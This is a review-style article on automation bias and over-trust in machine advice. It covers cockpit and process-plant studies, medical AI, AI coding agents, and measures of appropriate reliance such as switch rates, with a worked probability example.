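# Automation Bias and Over-Trust in Machine Recommendations, in Individuals and in Teams

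## People who decide with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead people to miss problems the machine did not flag, or to follow wrong recommendations despite available contrary evidence. Over-trust, an attitude that often underlies this bias, is trusting a machine more than its reliability in the case at hand justifies. Psychologists and engineers developed much of this vocabulary through work on cockpits and process-plant control rooms. Researchers now apply it to software that reads medical images and to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step.

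In all these settings, a machine recommends or warns and a person decides. The machine is a *decision aid*, whether it is a buzzer or an AI agent. Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes its use in AI research, with a person as the judge and an AI as the advisor.

Suppose an alarm in a cockpit signals a fire in one engine. The crew decide whether to shut the engine down, and can check other instruments first. In a hospital, software draws a box around a shadow on a mammogram. The radiologist decides whether the patient needs a biopsy, and still has to read the rest of the image, where the software marked nothing. In an office, an AI agent receives a table of sales figures and a question, and a few minutes later returns a finished analysis that recommends closing two shops. The manager can accept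 the analysis, question it or redo the work.

The person's job gets harder across that series. The alarm concerns one condition, which the crew can check by other means. The analysis contains dozens of choices (which rows to drop, which years to compare) that the manager never made and may never notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same progression in AI systems. Overseers once judged a single output, such as a risk score. Later they had to judge long texts with no single correct answer to compare them with, and now agents produce intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

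### Why a person stays in the arrangement

People stay involved in these decisions first of all to catch errors. Developers build agents to work in situations that nobody listed in advance, so, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list all their possible failures in advance, and someone has to watch the system while it runs. A person may also know things that the machine does not, such as that the March sales figures include a single huge order. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) count this contextual knowledge among human strengths, along with ethical judgment and the ability to adapt when a case differs from the machine's training data. Someone also has to answer for the result, which is why the review argues that people must keep the final decision in fields such as healthcare and aviation.

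The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, and it names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Organisations that deploy these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, observe that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI performs the routine work. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warned policymakers against "carelessly placing a human in the loop" and asked them to regulate person and machine as one system. They argue that such a system has problems of its own that the law rarely takes into account.

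These reasons all assume that people are able and willing to check the machine. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, doubted that they are able to. He surveyed 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes his conclusions, people largely cannot do what the policies require, so the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems and create a false sense of security.

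People can miss a defect in code written with a machine's help and still be confident in the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned everyone that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

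Ability mattered. Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven members. Effort probably mattered too. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but part of that difference may be the time it takes to repair code. Scrutiny also seems to wear off quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These are small numbers from a laboratory, where nobody had to deal with the consequences of faulty code.

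Outside the laboratory, an agent may ask for permission repeatedly. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking but stop paying attention to what they approve.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why checking is so hard, concerns process plants. It starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The job is then mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

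Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Takeovers also usually happen when something is already wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

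Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Even a skilled person needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must step in within seconds has no time to do this.

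Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated plant was harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone must notice when an alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the plant installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, who must now judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, no person can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only ask whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which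 rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Some regulators require regular practice, which is consistent with her view. Gan and Gan report that in the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type during the previous 90 days to serve.

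The evidence on skill loss is less clear than the rules. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the live image. All of these examinations were done without the software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, doctors found at least one adenoma (a benign growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of the examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after. A change in season or patients could explain some of the drop.

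A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar marker. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the marker and in 27.2 percent after the researchers took it away. The odds ratio, unadjusted for differences between patients, was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which does not rule out a modest loss.

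Both studies are a mild test of Bainbridge's argument. The operators she described had stopped running the process, but a doctor with a marker on the screen still steers the instrument and looks at the bowel all day. A manager who has an agent write every analysis is closer to the operators' position than to the doctor's.

Gan and Gan have since put Bainbridge's last irony into a formal model. Let *K* be human skill, *G* the precision of an automated checker, and *m* the chance that an error gets past both while the checker works. Skill lowers *m*, but under their main assumptions it lowers *m* by less when *G* is high (∂²*m*/∂*K*∂*G* > 0). An hour of practice therefore adds less safety on an ordinary day once the checker improves, and an organisation that weighs costs pays for fewer hours. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the weakest checker catches 86.8 percent of errors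 on an ordinary day, and one with the best checker catches 99.3 percent. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the weakest checker detects 75 percent of errors, and the one with the best detects 21.5 percent. The figures depend on the chosen parameters, and the gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods because retraining starts at once. Their addition to Bainbridge is that this happens without carelessness, because the model's decision makers foresee the loss of skill and accept it.

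### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted what people do with automation into four kinds, including use and misuse. *Use* is an operator voluntarily switching a machine on or off. *Misuse* is relying on a machine too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automatic navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

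*Disuse* means neglecting a machine that could have helped. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers, and Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. False alarms are a common cause, and Parasuraman and Riley trace them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm sounds for 99 percent of real faults and 1 percent of healthy readings, and one reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault. In a million readings, the alarm will catch 99 of the 100 faults but also sound falsely about 10,000 times, so an operator who learns to ignore it will be right about 99 percent of the times it sounds.

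*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on the people involved. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do, much as Bainbridge had described. Abuse can also promote misuse and disuse, so a lapse that looks like one operator's carelessness may have started with a design or management decision.

### Reliability, trust, reliance and mental models

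To explain why people misuse one machine and neglect another, researchers separate the machine's properties from what the person thinks and does. *Reliability*, a property of the machine, is how often its output is correct on a given kind of case, and it can vary between kinds. A *mental model* is the person's internal picture of what the machine does, how it does it and where it goes wrong. This picture can be false. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced programmers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

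*Trust* is an attitude, which Lee and See define as the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could lose something. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still uses that wording. Lee and See objected that a willingness is already an intention to act, and that defining trust this way confuses its effects with those of workload or self-confidence. In the model they adopted, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Calibration is the match between trust and the machine's actual capability.

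*Reliance* is the degree to which a person acts on the machine's output. Agreement with the machine is a poor measure of reliance, since the person might have reached the same answer alone. Participants in many experiments therefore decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. One measure, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls the switch rate, is how often people adopt the machine's answer when their first answer differed from it.

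People tend to rely on machines they trust, but trust and reliance don't always occur together. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it but has no time to engage it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, one of whom thought AI was "terrible at math" but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

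Programmers show the same split on a larger scale. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that, among more than 49,000 developers surveyed, use of AI tools rose while trust in their output fell. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84 percent used such tools or planned to, and 33 percent trusted the accuracy of the code. Answers to a questionnaire about trust are therefore weak evidence of what people will do with a machine's advice.

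Relying on a machine's advice is not necessarily a mistake. If the machine is right more often than the person, following it is usually sensible, and a radiologist who refused to on principle would miss tumours. It is harder to judge whether deference is a mistake when the decision belongs to a flight crew, a medical board or a project team. The members hear the same advice, but they may trust the machine to different degrees and understand the problem differently, and each may assume that somebody else has checked.

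## Automation bias as missed problems and wrong advice followed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which researchers call *omission errors* and *commission errors*. A radiologist makes an omission error when they overlook a tumour because the software left it unmarked. A crew makes a commission error when they shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, although every other instrument reads normal.

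The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in work on airline cockpits with NASA's Ames Research Center. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used it in its subtitle. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) defined it as the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

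Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, applied the term to the flawed decision process instead of the errors. If a manager accepts an agent's analysis unread and it happens to be right, that is automation bias under the 2009 definition but not under the 1998 one, which requires an error. The later definition is more useful because a habit of not checking exists before the machine first fails. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, defines the term as over-reliance on an automated system. That definition leaves out what the person did with the other evidence, which the founding experiments measured.

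### The student experiment

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty undergraduates sat one at a time at a computer that simulated some of the work of flying. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, or when gauges went into the red. The eight flights, each just over eight minutes long, contained 100 of these events in total.

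Half the students also had an automated monitor, which announced events and told them what to do. It gave the right direction for 88 events, missed six and gave a wrong direction for six. The experimenters had warned these students that the monitor could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Each time the monitor failed, evidence of the failure was therefore on the screen.

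| Events | Average student with the monitor | Average student without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the monitor | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 on which the monitor stayed silent | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a wrong prompt from the monitor | 3.9 wrong directions followed | no prompt to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Students with the monitor missed 41 percent of the events it did not flag, compared with 3 percent of the same events for students without it. When the monitor gave a wrong direction, students followed it 65 percent of the time. Only one student never followed a wrong direction, and 23 percent followed all six.

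The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. But they averaged 88.7, and a student who obeyed every prompt and looked at nothing else would have scored 88. As Skitka noted, the students performed almost exactly at the level of the automation.

These students underestimated the monitor. It was 94 percent reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct directions, but they estimated both figures at about 82 percent. Students who thought it had given more wrong directions made fewer commission errors (*r* = −0.44), though they may have thought so because they had caught more of the wrong directions. Students who felt more strongly that the monitor had taken over some of their responsibility made more commission errors (*r* = 0.66).

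The students were earning course credit and faced no penalty for pressing the wrong button. The monitor also failed on 12 of 100 events, far more often than would be acceptable in an airliner.

### The pilots and the false fire alarm

Professional pilots made the same kinds of mistake in simulators. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues staged an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75 percent of the pilots with this checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those with a traditional checklist.

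For the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues recruited pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have replaced most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system falsely signaled an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would reveal a real one.

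Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier reports that pilots also justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators of a fire that had not been present. She calls this a phantom memory and suspects that experience can contribute to it, because experienced pilots know what a fire should look like on the panel and may see what they expect. The pilots gave their accounts after the flight, so they may have misread the panel at the time or misremembered it later. In either case, a pilot who never checked the other indicators could sincerely tell an accident investigator that they had checked them.

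Jovchevski and colleagues note that the experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones. Pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarizes a later simulator study of ice on the aircraft, which pilots can partly detect by feel. Compared with having no aid, pilots made more correct decisions when the advice was correct and did worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it against what they could feel. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only named the type of icing. Manzey and colleagues did not find this difference in their own experiment with 56 engineering students, where bias appeared regardless of how much of the job the aid took over.

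### Not looking, or looking and discounting

People could make commission errors because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look and give it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by showing people all the evidence. In one study, 70 students imagined that a flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They made 18 choices, each time knowing how often the computer and the gauges were right. The students generally followed the more reliable source, and their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer).

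This suggests that commission errors come mostly from not looking, but the evidence is indirect, because pilots do not get a percentage for each instrument and the students in the study did not have to find any information themselves.

Skitka also found that some apparent deference to machines may be a preference for action. In another study, 61 students imagined running a nuclear plant where either the computer or the gauges indicated a shutdown and the other showed no problem. They leaned towards the computer when it indicated a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges did (−0.38). In the simulated flights, the false prompts typically called for action while the instruments implied that none was needed. Some students may have followed the prompts because they called for action, and would have followed a gauge just as readily.

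### Complacency and attention

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated flight while automation monitored the engine gauges. Participants were supposed to notice when the automation occasionally missed a fault. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. People detected far fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught nearly all of its failures.

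Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought complacency and automation bias together in a 2010 review. They argued that complacent operators, who don't monitor an automated process, and biased decision makers, who don't check a recommendation, have both turned their attention elsewhere. Attention is limited, other tasks compete for it, and people have little reason to check a machine that usually works. Jovchevski and colleagues quote the review as also describing both phenomena as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system".

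The best evidence for the attention account comes from experiments that record what people look at. Manzey and colleagues used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an automated aid named the fault when something broke. For most faults, the operator could verify the diagnosis by opening two to four readings. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds after a mouse click, so the clicks showed who had checked. In two earlier studies of people supervising a life-support system, 21 percent and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not checked everything they needed to, and people who had never seen the aid fail were the least thorough.

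Manzey and colleagues concluded from a further experiment that incomplete checking was only part of the explanation. Some people may see the contrary reading and discount it. Others seem to look at it without taking it in, which the researchers compare to a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

Other results fit the attention account less well. In the 1999 experiment, students with the monitor steered no better than those without it and found the work just as difficult. If they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, also found automation bias in people with only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace. Competing work evidently makes people check less, but they may also check less because the machine seems to be handling the task.

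Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single failing, and organisations then respond with training or new procedures that do not address all the causes.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias by how the person handles contrary evidence. In *weak* automation bias, the person follows the machine's advice, or does nothing because it raised no alert, without consulting the available contrary evidence. In *strong* automation bias, the person knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

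Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no advice. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown that the advice was wrong.

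As examples of strong bias, they cite pathologists who replaced a correct estimate with the software's wrong one, and a game in which people chose whether to cooperate with a stranger. Each participant first judged the stranger from a record of earlier choices. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated when they got no advice, and 44 percent did when they got advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. These participants had already formed a view against cooperating, so a failure to look at the record cannot explain the difference.

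The two forms call for different kinds of blame. Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak bias as negligence. In a high-stakes job, someone who had a duty to check and could have done so ought to have known better, even if they meant no harm. In strong bias the person did look, so the fault lies in what they call epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this compromises the person's autonomy and their duty to exercise human judgment. They accept that deference can be rational when a machine reliably outperforms people on a task they cannot verify.

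Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as available if someone with the right expertise could recognise it as contradictory "with optimal cognitive effort". They excuse people who could not realistically use the evidence because of workload or poor design. Even so, optimal effort is a demanding standard. The vigilance experiments Bainbridge described suggest that nobody can sustain it through a quiet night shift, so an operator who misses a reading at four in the morning may be less to blame than whoever planned the shift.

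The scheme also fits badly when an operator opens a reading but doesn't take it in, because the operator has neither failed to consult it nor knowingly set it aside. In a log of mouse clicks, this would look like strong bias, although the operator's state of mind was closer to weak bias. An investigator with only the log could wrongly blame the operator for knowingly setting the reading aside.

### Anchoring, obedience and ordinary error

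In *anchoring*, a first number pulls later estimates towards it. The number can come from any source, such as a colleague or a roll of the dice, and it can affect even people who then examine the evidence carefully. Automation bias requires a machine but not a number, and an omission error can occur when the machine gives no message at all. The two biases can occur together, for example when a doctor starts from the software's diagnosis and adjusts it too little. To tell them apart, a researcher could give another group the same figure from a human source. If it pulls their estimates just as strongly, the effect does not depend on the machine.

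Obedience to the computer is harder to separate from other causes of automation bias. Aviation Today lists three explanations that Skitka and colleagues considered: authority, because people may see the computer as smarter than themselves and do what it tells them; the tendency to take the path of least effort; and social loafing, in which people work less hard when they share a task. In a 2000 paper that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief in the computer's superior judgment. That belief had strongly predicted compliance in earlier work, where contrary information was easy to get. Authority may therefore matter most when people already have the evidence, while the tendency to avoid effort may matter most when they have to look for it.

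People can also follow a machine's recommendation without believing it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could predict how a defendant would behave. They still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since it results from institutional pressure rather than trust in the machine.

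Students without the monitor still missed 3 percent of the critical events, so a single miss by a student with the monitor does not prove automation bias. The evidence of bias in that experiment is that students with the monitor missed far more, 41 percent.

An accident can also involve automation without any bias towards its advice. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg. Mosier cites the view that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a different mode, in which the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute. On this view, the automation carried out an instruction the pilots did not know they had given, and had not recommended the steep descent. The pilots' failure to notice the descent rate might still count as an omission error if they missed it because no warning sounded.

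### Hard cases

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, someone who had no time to check a recommendation does not show automation bias, because the contrary evidence was not available in practice. They apply this to Lavender, an AI system the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets during the Gaza war. Evidence suggests that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target before approving it. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts could not have verified the target in that time, the resulting wrongful killings were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this looks more like abuse, and responsibility shifts towards whoever set the pace of approvals.

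More often, people have some time but not enough. Mosier and colleagues found in 2007 that pilots generally took longer and double-checked more when their instruments disagreed. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. A pilot who has time to check only two of five gauges may pick the wrong two by bad luck. Missing a problem is automation bias if the pilot had time to check all five but stopped early because the computer had already given an answer.

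A person may also doubt a machine in general but have no evidence about the particular case. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators followed the system's threat classification although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Those faults were a good reason to check further, but they did not show that a particular aircraft was friendly. If the operators had a practical way to check and did not use it, their error was a weak form of automation bias. If they had no way to check, the definition does not clearly apply.

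Automation bias is hardest to judge when a person checks the machine's advice and is still persuaded by it. Suppose a radiologist sees nothing unusual in an image, notices that the software has marked a spot, looks again and orders a biopsy. The spot turns out to be harmless. If the software is right more often than the radiologist about such spots, following it was reasonable, and the unnecessary biopsy does not make the decision biased.

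Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that most supposed strong automation bias is just people who doubt their own judgment sensibly relying on a machine with a good record. They reply that whether trust is well calibrated depends on what the machine can do, not on the person's self-confidence. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but is not confident, and the software labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the software's data contain too few people with irregular gig-work incomes like this applicant's, but follows its recommendation anyway because it has usually been right.

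The example is convincing because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the software on this application. Without that reason, an officer with the same doubts could reasonably have followed the software's recommendation, even if the applicant would have repaid the loan.

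## When reliance on a machine is too much

A loan officer who follows good software and turns down an applicant who would have repaid can still have decided sensibly, so the standard for when deference is a mistake should not depend on how the case turned out. The usual standard is to follow the machine when, given everything the person can see, it is more likely to be right than they are.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this "strategy-graded" reliance. They reject the "outcome-graded" standard, under which people rely appropriately if they accept right advice and turn down wrong advice. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications. The software predicts that both borrowers will repay, a loan officer approves both loans, and one borrower defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, the officer was right to rely on the software for the loan that was repaid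 and wrong to rely on it for the other, although the applications were identical.

*Over-reliance* is following a machine's recommendation when the evidence available to the person was against it, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a recommendation which that evidence supported. Many experimenters instead count every piece of wrong advice that a participant accepts as over-reliance, because outcomes are easier to score than evidence. Their figures therefore include people who had no way of knowing the advice was wrong.

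### A worked example

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70 percent of the time, while a machine is right 80 percent of the time. Their errors are independent, so a question that defeats the person is no more likely than any other to defeat the machine. Out of 100 questions, one would expect these counts:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
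| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The person and the machine disagree on 38 questions. Each question has only two possible answers, so one of them must be right each time. The machine is right on 24 of the 38 (63 percent), and the person is right on the other 14. If nothing distinguishes these questions from one another, the person should follow the machine on all of them, even though this will give the wrong answer on 14 (37 percent). An observer who saw only those 14 would see someone repeatedly giving up a correct answer for a machine's wrong one.

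If a person who is right 90 percent of the time uses the same machine, the two disagree on 26 questions, and the machine is right on only 8 of them, or 31 percent. This person should normally keep their own answer. If *m* is the machine's accuracy and *p* the person's, the odds that the machine is right in a disagreement are *m*/(1 − *m*) divided by *p*/(1 − *p*). These odds are about 1.7 to 1 for the first person (4 divided by 2.33) and about 0.4 to 1 for the second (4 divided by 9).

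The person's accuracy matters as much as the machine's, but designers often ignore it. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, describe systems that encourage users to doubt the AI whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This is bad advice when the user is even less likely than the AI to be right on that case.

Real errors are seldom independent, since a blurred image is hard for everyone. Suppose the 70 percent person and the 80 percent machine both fail on the same 15 of 100 questions, instead of 6. They now disagree on only 20, and the machine is right on 15 of those, or 75 percent. This strengthens the case for following the machine when they disagree, but a second opinion helps less because both are wrong on 15 questions, where choosing between them cannot give the right answer. The counts change again when several people hear the same advice, and they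 mean little when no answer is clearly right.

### Measuring how people use advice

In the original example, a person who never follows the machine gets 70 answers right, and one who always follows it gets 80. Someone who picked the right answer in every disagreement would get 94, missing only the six questions that the person and the machine both got wrong.

Whether anyone can get from 80 towards 94 depends on the kind of errors the machine makes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) separate random errors, which show no pattern, from systematic ones, which a person might learn to recognise. If all the errors are random, they write, people should always follow the machine when it is better than they are on average, and never when it is worse. If the errors are systematic, judging case by case is worthwhile.

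Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of how well people do this, both based on answers given before and after the advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who was initially wrong switches to the right answer when the machine's advice is right. In the example, it is the share of the 24 questions in the lower left of the table on which the person switches. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who was initially right keeps their answer when the advice is wrong. In the example, it is the share of the 14 questions in the upper right on which the person doesn't switch.

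| How the person handles disagreements | Own errors corrected | Own correct answers kept | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the machine | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Always follows the machine | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Always picks the right side | 100% | 100% | 94 |

The measures leave out the 62 questions on which person and machine agree at first. An older way of scoring, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts it as over-reliance when a person starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice and keeps it. By that method, even someone who ignored the machine completely would be scored as over-relying six times. Of the 22 experiments in their review, ten took the traditional view and ten used the newer measures.

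Neither measure is very informative alone, because a general increase in deference raises one and lowers the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways of explaining an AI's advice. Explanations that included examples led people to correct more of their own errors than explanations that only pointed to important features. But people who saw examples also kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who got no explanation.

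To judge whether people rely too much on a machine, it helps to compare how often they switch to good advice with how often they switch to bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues had participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The 100 people who got advice without explanations corrected 29.6 percent of their own errors when the advice was right, and kept 71.9 percent of their own correct answers when it was wrong. The researchers took this to mean that participants were good at rejecting wrong advice and relied too little on correct advice. However, participants also switched to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They seldom changed their minds, and the quality of the advice seems to have made little difference.

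It is also doubtful that the participants relied on the machine too little. The software was generally 86 percent accurate, but the experimenters chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. The participants were right on 55.5 percent of these reviews without help. By the decision rule, they would do better on average by keeping their own answers, though they didn't have the figures to work this out.

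*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, in tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in 62 percent of those disagreements, very close to the figure in the worked example. People adopted the AI's answer in 34 percent of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80 percent of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

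They switched to good advice 34 percent of the time and to bad advice 20 percent of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they switched too rarely to benefit much. At those rates, the person in the worked example would get 75 questions right, no better than by tossing a coin in each disagreement and five fewer than by always taking the advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give these two problems separate names. What they call a person's reliance level is the switch rate, written as a probability:

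γ = Pr(final answer = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ person's answer)

A person's level of reliance on a machine, γ, can be compared with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. A person with a higher γ than this over-relies, and one with a lower γ under-relies. *Reliance loss* is the payoff lost by following the machine too often or too seldom. *Discrimination loss* is the further payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases.

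Suppose the questions in the worked example contain enough clues to show which advice is good. The rational decision-maker then follows the machine in 24 of the 38 disagreements and gets 94 questions right. A person who switches at the rates Berger and colleagues found follows it in about 11. If all 11 had good advice, that person would get 81 right, 13 fewer than the rational decision-maker, and this difference is the reliance loss. The person gets about 75 right, and the further difference of 6 is the discrimination loss.

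If the questions contain no clues, always deferring to the machine is optimal, since the rational decision-maker also follows it in all 38 disagreements. When there are clues, always deferring is over-reliance and leads to 14 fewer correct answers. Experimenters therefore can't call deference excessive unless they know what participants could have found out.

Good use of advice does not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld describe two people who are right 80 percent and 50 percent of the time on their own. Both work with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time, but they can always verify its answers. Both use its advice flawlessly, and they end up being right 82 and 55 percent of the time.

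### Calibration, and why one accuracy figure misleads

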